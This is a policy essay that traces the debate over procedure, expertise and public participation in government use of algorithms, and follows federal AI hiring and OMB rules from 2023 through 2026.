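Bagley is writing about administrative law in general and is not answering Mulligan, but his argument is easy to use against her proposal. It adds an expert review, a published study, public engagement and possible lawsuits to a procurement process that Mulligan and Bamberger themselves call burdensome and slow, and it removes no existing step. Mulligan and Bamberger cite the history of environmental review as proof that a required study can make an agency think, whereas Bagley says the law requiring such reviews made litigation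 a regular part of building highways and power plants. Both articles cite Serge Taylor's 1984 book on environmental review, *Making Bureaucracies Think*.

Procedure can even keep the public out. Jenny Mattingley, a former OMB official interviewed by Statecraft alongside Bagley, said that under the Paperwork Reduction Act, asking more than ten people the same question could trigger a review lasting months, so an agency designing a form for veterans might never test it with them. The White House has since told agencies that the limit no longer applies to this kind of testing, on which 18F's prototypes depend. Bagley added that such rules last because the groups that learn to use them will fight to keep them.

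His argument has spread beyond law schools. An essay from the Niskanen Center lists Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka among the liberals who have embraced it. Pahlka helped found USDS, so someone can evidently want the technologists that Mulligan wants and still doubt the value of more process.

Former officials give a similar account. For the Roosevelt Institute's *Building a More Effective, Responsive Government* (2025), two Biden administration veterans interviewed more than 45 of the administration's senior appointees. The report describes agencies as "risk-averse, incremental, and wed to process at the expense of outcomes", and one of its 161 ideas is for Congress to waive the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for some new programs. The interviewees all worked on economic policy and were explaining why their own agenda had moved slowly, so their accounts are better evidence of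 the delay than of what the procedures achieved. They were not discussing Mulligan's proposal, but part of their complaint supports it, because the report also blames the outsourcing of expertise and a system that passively takes in the views of well-funded lobbyists.

Mulligan and Bamberger's legal test limits the burden on agencies by leaving out internal systems and requiring less than full notice and comment, and shared guidance would save each agency from inventing its own review. Their main argument for the process is that when an agency skips it, the vendor makes the policy choice and nobody has to defend it. The delayed passport program also suggests that skipping the analysis may not save time. But Mulligan and Bamberger do not estimate how many systems would need their process or how long it would take, so they cannot show that the benefits justify the delay.

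The strength of Bagley's objection depends on what the system does. He is concerned with agencies that are too slow to protect workers or curb pollution, where delay hurts the people government is trying to help. But delay may protect people when a tool would flag them for detention or cut off their food stamps. If a tool would speed up disability claims, delay hurts applicants because they wait longer for faster decisions with every month of review.

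It also depends on who enforces the procedure. Bagley is mainly concerned with legal requirements, because an agency can drop a step it adopted voluntarily. He would have little objection to a central team that offers optional guidance, but he would object to a right to sue over a missing record.

Other writers accept much of Bagley's diagnosis but still want more participation, provided that it comes earlier. Rahman, in *Participation and Power* (2026), names Bagley among the critics he is answering but does not mention Mulligan. He concedes that open meetings and comment periods favor people with time and money and can give small groups a veto, but he blames the way agencies design participation. If agencies consult people after years of work, objections are hard to accept and the public can change only details. Rahman would convene a representative group while the options are still open,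 let it learn from experts, and support it with dedicated staff and a central office.

Rahman goes further in regional planning and suggests that the group's decision could replace later chances to block a project, including some review in court. The 2019 article adds early involvement but keeps the lawsuit at the end. Limiting later review in exchange for early involvement might be reasonable for an agency's choice of cutoff. It could hardly apply to a constitutional claim like the one over gender in *Loomis*, because no panel of residents could settle that claim on a defendant's behalf.

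Rahman describes several promising local experiments but does not compare their speed or results with those of ordinary procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation IS the Ingenuity We Need* describes a case where participation sped up a project. Plans for a bridge over the St. Croix River, between Minnesota and Wisconsin, had been stuck for five decades when 28 stakeholder groups took part in a structured negotiation and shaped the bridge's location and design. Its authors helped write OMB's January 2025 guidance on participation, so they had reason to choose a success. The bridge's opponents also knew they had a stake in it, whereas people whom a fraud model will wrongly flag usually don't know the model exists, which makes them much harder to invite.

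### When experts and the public disagree

Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge that expertise and public involvement, the two halves of their proposal, can conflict. Experts can crowd out the public by treating a dispute over values as a technical question, as Northpointe did when it answered ProPublica. Well-intentioned experts can do it too. Mulligan and Bamberger admit that when 18F and USDS developed their web standards in the open, the process suited other experts better than lay people. Committees of specialists largely drive policy in the organ network, and transplant doctors fill about half the seats on its board.

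In the foreword to the Roosevelt Institute report, Elizabeth Wilkins describes open resistance to public outreach at the FTC, where she was chief of staff when it revised its merger guidelines. The commission received more than 5,000 comments and also sought out people who rarely take part, such as workers and farmers. Some staff objected, in the name of expertise, that this outreach was one-sided and would look biased. Wilkins regards the objection as a symptom of what is wrong with agencies. It had some merit, though, because an agency can do much to shape the views it hears by choosing whom to consult.

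Public involvement can also hinder experts. Staff have to spend time reading thousands of comments, and some commenters will ask for the impossible, such as a risk score that satisfies two incompatible standards of fairness. An engineer who finds that a model has started to fail needs to fix it that week, without waiting for a hearing.

The article largely proposes a division of labor. Experts identify the choices and work out their consequences, the public argues about which consequences it prefers, and the agency decides and gives its reasons. The impact assessment connects these steps, and publicly provided experts help lay people follow the argument. This works well for the court's cutoff, where the whole choice fits in a small table.

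Mulligan and Bamberger's scheme works less well when nobody has noticed that there is a choice. They concede that deciding which parts of a system are political is itself a political decision, but under their scheme experts would usually draw up the first list of those parts. In the food stamp case, the question of whether one model should cover all shoppers came to light only after the department had disqualified the shops. A published assessment would let outsiders add to the list if they heard about it in time.

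The article also does not say what should happen when the public understands the experts' advice and still rejects it. Rahman asks whether participants merely advise officials or share the power to decide. In the 2019 proposal, they advise. The agency decides, subject to court review, so the result depends heavily on whom the agency employs and whether its leaders want to listen.

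## Government service and the loss of federal technologists, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the Biden administration appointed Mulligan deputy US chief technology officer for policy, a post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*, her duties included making sure that technical and data expertise informed government policy and advising the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI research and policy across the government. By February 2024 she was principal deputy chief technology officer. An archived White House page also lists her as director of the National AI Initiative Office.

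That month she spoke at State of the Net, a technology policy conference. In *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan* (2024), she argued that agencies need technical leaders when they decide how to use and design a technology, as well as when they deploy it. A few weeks later she told ACM that her team's core mission was to bring data scientists and technologists "into the highest levels of policymaking". She said part of their value was in helping officials see when technology could not contribute to a solution.

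The experts Mulligan described in 2024 would be involved earlier than engineers lent to agencies under the 2019 idea. They could argue against adopting a fraud model, for example, whereas an engineer lent to review a vendor's answers about the model would arrive after someone had decided to adopt it.

### The hiring drive and the 2024 rules

President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and much of Mulligan's speech described what agencies were doing under it. One measure was a hiring drive that used existing programs such as USDS, and the Office of Personnel Management made it easier for agencies to hire technical staff quickly. Mulligan said the government needed privacy professionals as well as data scientists to enforce the law and manage the risks of its own systems. Many agencies had also named a chief AI officer to advise their leaders and track their AI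 projects.

OMB had meanwhile published draft rules for the government's own use of AI. For systems that affect people's rights or safety, agencies would have to write an impact assessment, consult the people concerned, test the system under real conditions, obtain an independent evaluation and keep monitoring the results. OMB issued the final version in March 2024. In her speech, Mulligan also urged her audience to answer OMB's call for comments on privacy impact assessments.

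That September, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) extended the approach to AI purchases. It required agencies to include officials with expertise in fields such as AI, privacy and civil rights when deciding what to buy, and to budget for managing the risks. It addressed the procurement mindset more directly than the other 2024 measures did.

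The measures covered much of what Mulligan and Bamberger proposed in 2019. They went further on staffing, because the hiring drive placed recruits throughout the government. The required impact assessment was less demanding than the one in the article. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) lists the minimum contents of the required assessment as the system's intended use, its risks and the quality of its data. An agency could cover all of these without explaining why it had chosen to predict re-arrest or why it had set the cutoff where it did.

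The 2024 rules were also looser on public involvement. As Mulligan, Marda and Wang (2026) observe in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, agencies had to consult affected people about a system's design but could choose how. The rules had hardly any counterpart to contestable design. Affected people could ask for a human to consider their case or opt out of the AI, but these options did not help staff question the system while using it. In the 2019 article, courts were to deal with failures to give reasons, while the 2024 rules relied on chief AI officers and OMB.

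In July 2024, OSTP co-hosted an event where officials and academics compared ways of involving the public in the design of government algorithms. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, Mulligan and eleven co-authors (Saxena, Chambers et al., 2025) proposed a workshop to continue the discussion. One of their ideas was to write participation into the vendor's contract, for example by requiring the company to hold community workshops. A procurement rule would then serve a policymaking purpose, but the company selling the system would run the consultation about it. The group acknowledged that there was limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. They cited Amsterdam as a model for such contracts, but the city was still working out how to judge whether vendors had met its guidelines.

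### Mulligan's part in the rules

OSTP advises the president and coordinates policy, while OMB writes the rules that agencies must follow when they use or buy AI. Biden signed the executive order, and OMB director Shalanda Young issued the two memoranda. In her speech, Mulligan credited OMB with the draft rules. She described one project as her own team's work with the Justice and Homeland Security departments, preparing recommendations on police use of facial recognition and predictive algorithms. Biden had assigned that work in an order he signed in May 2022, before she arrived.

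There is little evidence that her scholarship shaped these policies. When she was appointed, she said she was excited to bring insights from her research to the job. She later told ACM that having scientists and researchers in government had aided the executive order, but she did not say who contributed which provisions.

Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, writes that the Biden administration adopted the theory of "procurement as policy", which is also the title of Mulligan and Bamberger's 2019 article. Goodman does not mention Mulligan and uses the phrase differently. She means that the government used its buying power to push vendors toward safer products for everyone. Mulligan and Bamberger meant that an agency makes policy when it accepts the choices built into a product.

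Many of the ideas also had other sources. Agencies began listing their AI uses under an order from the first Trump administration, and Congress had directed OMB to write rules for AI contracts. OSTP had published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, before Mulligan joined. She and her 2026 co-authors trace the 2024 rules' focus on particular uses of AI to that document. She held a senior advisory post while the government adopted rules close to her proposals, but officials could have arrived at most of them without her articles.

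### The loss of the recruits

President Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025. His Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for its first four months, took over USDS and renamed it the US DOGE Service. Musk's team also closed 18F, which had helped the Internal Revenue Service build Direct File, a free tax-filing system. Bennett reports in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (TIME, April 2025) that DOGE also fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms.

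Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who worked on the hiring drive, told TIME that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. She estimated that about 10 percent of them were still in the federal government. Her estimate was informal, and she made it after resigning 23 days into the new administration.

Many of the recruits were vulnerable because they were new. Federal employees are easier to dismiss during probation, which can last up to three years, depending on the agency. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that, of the AI-specific jobs agencies had listed since 2016, at least a quarter were posted in 2024 or later. Brookings says reports about USDS and 18F show that at least some technical talent left, but that it is unclear how many new AI hires were dismissed simply because they were easier to remove. Langevin, who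 notes that the Department of Homeland Security also lost its AI Corps, says it is now hard to tell where the remaining experts work.

Mulligan told TIME that the administration's actions had "denuded the government of talent" and that many people would now think twice about working there. She emphasized stability, saying that employees should not have to wonder each day whether they still have a job. Her claim about lost talent fits Quirarte's estimate. The later hiring figures don't test her prediction about recruitment well, because they show that agencies advertised fewer jobs, not whether people were less willing to apply. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs specifying AI skills in 2024, and Brookings counted only 160 full-time listings requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report.

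The cuts are also relevant to the choice between a central team and experts inside each agency. The administration closed or took over the central teams. Experts spread across the agencies had little protection either, because most had arrived in the same eighteen months and many were still on probation.

### The 2025 memoranda

On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced both of the 2024 memoranda. It kept the chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses and many of the safeguards. Langevin compared the old and new rules for high-risk systems, and the main differences are these:

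| | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Intended use, risks, quality of the data | Also expected benefit, costs, and the signature of an official who accepts the risk |
| Testing before use | Agency must test | Agency must test |
| Independent review | Chief AI officer or an advisory board | Anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with regular reviews of risk | Agency decides how often and how thoroughly to reassess |
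| Informing the public | Agency must give notice in plain language | OMB encourages agencies to consult users and the public |
| Discrimination | Agency must look for it and reduce it | Agency must document possible effects on civil rights |
| People affected | Human review, remedies and a way to opt out | Remedies or appeals |

The new assessment is closer to the 2019 proposals in one way, because a named official is accountable for the risk. But without a notice that a system is in use, few people will know there is a choice to object to. This weakens political visibility more than readers might infer from the rest of the table.

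Small, temporary pilot projects are now exempt from the full requirements if the chief AI officer approves and tracks them. This makes sense for testing a tool, but a pilot that screens benefit claims can still harm the claimants.

Langevin reads both sets of rules as treating AI as high-risk when its output is "a principal basis" for an important decision, but Brookings says the 2024 rules also covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories and found that 175 had kept their high-risk label and 32 had lost it, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the change by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

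That test fits Mulligan's argument poorly, because a score can influence an official without being the main reason for the decision. A federal agency could avoid the extra safeguards by saying that its decision would have been the same without the tool, as the judge in *Loomis* said of COMPAS.

Goodman says the new purchasing rules eliminate nearly all of the old ones, and points out that OMB dropped its guidance on generative AI and the requirement to follow the government's own AI risk framework. But OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) still requires agencies to assemble a team of officials with varied expertise and, where practicable, to test competing products before choosing one. Contracts must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and any independent evaluation must use the agency's own data, which the vendor should not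 be able to see. These terms address the 2019 complaint about vendors who restrict testing, provided the agency employs someone who can design the tests.

Mulligan, Marda and Wang are more generous to the Trump administration than Goodman is. They write that it "reissued" the 2024 rules on using AI and left the testing requirements intact. That is a fair description of the rules' overall structure, but Langevin's comparison shows larger changes in what agencies must tell the public and in what they must do about discrimination.

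The administration presents the changes as a deliberate break from the earlier approach. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* calls that approach risk-averse and promises to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" so that agencies can improve services faster. Its examples include software that helps doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs find lung nodules in cancer screening. Delaying such software can harm patients, as Bagley's critique of procedure would predict. Federal technologists whom Brookings interviewed also described a cautious culture, and several who had expanded successful pilots said they had needed a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment.

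The same fact sheet redefines chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They still have to manage the risks of high-impact systems, so the same official promotes AI and can waive a safeguard. The officers' duties came from an OMB memorandum rather than a statute like the one Bamberger and Mulligan wanted for privacy officers, so OMB could change them by issuing another memorandum.

The administration also wants more technologists. The memorandum on using AI directs agencies to recruit people who have run AI systems, and by late 2025 the administration had launched the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for two years. Langevin describes the recruits as early in their careers. The program resembles the USDS "tours" that Mulligan and Bamberger praised and has the same drawback, since the experts may leave while a system is still in use. Brookings' *How DOGE's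 modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) calls such programs helpful but insufficient without permanent staff, and adds that employees who oppose a change can wait for the temporary experts to leave.

### What agencies use and who checks it

Agencies have still adopted AI quickly. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69 percent from 2024 and about five times the 2023 total. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for part of the growth. The agencies' inventories are also uneven, since some offices listed ordinary statistical software and the Defense Department is exempt. Agencies classified 445 of the uses as high-impact.

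Contractors were involved in developing 72 percent of the uses already in operation whose development agencies described. Projects not yet in operation were split roughly evenly between contractors and in-house staff. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building more of their newer systems themselves, or may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to put it into service. More than half of all entries gave no details about development, so the true share could be quite different.

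More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. An agency may have run the test or set up the appeal process without reporting it, but outsiders cannot check, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing an inventory. The figure covers only 2025, so it cannot show whether the loss of technologists made compliance worse. Compliance was already a problem by 2023, when a study that Langevin cites found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish the required inventories.

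The burden is heaviest on small agencies. Langevin gives the example of the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which works in criminal justice, the field that produced COMPAS. It was still developing its procedures for high-impact AI and for waiving the safeguards, while the Department of Homeland Security already had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems.

The Commerce Department has technical experts of a different kind at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The center evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart published results from their tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered skills such as software engineering and hacking, and whether the models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

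Mulligan, Marda and Wang consider such testing necessary but too narrow. They argue that the center relies heavily on methods and benchmarks from the industry it examines, and that harm usually depends on how people and organizations use a model. They compare focusing on the model alone to blaming the deaths in Hurricane Katrina only on the broken levee, when weak public services and other failing infrastructure also contributed. A benefits office could buy a model that passed all of the center's tests and still use it to reject valid claims, because the tests don't cover that office's data, rules or staff.

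Mulligan and her co-authors want the organization that uses an AI system to assess the risks of that use, with help from outside experts who have no stake in the product. This goes beyond the 2019 article, in which the public and outside experts mostly advised the agency. They would bring outside groups into decisions about how to reduce a risk, and sometimes into the work of reducing it. Their model is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose specialists identify abuse images so that many companies can remove them automatically.

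The essay also calls for more expertise inside government. It describes the recruitment of more than 250 experts under Biden as a promising start, but not yet on the scale required. It does not mention the dismissals. Quirarte estimates that about nine in ten of those recruits had already left nearly a year before the essay appeared.
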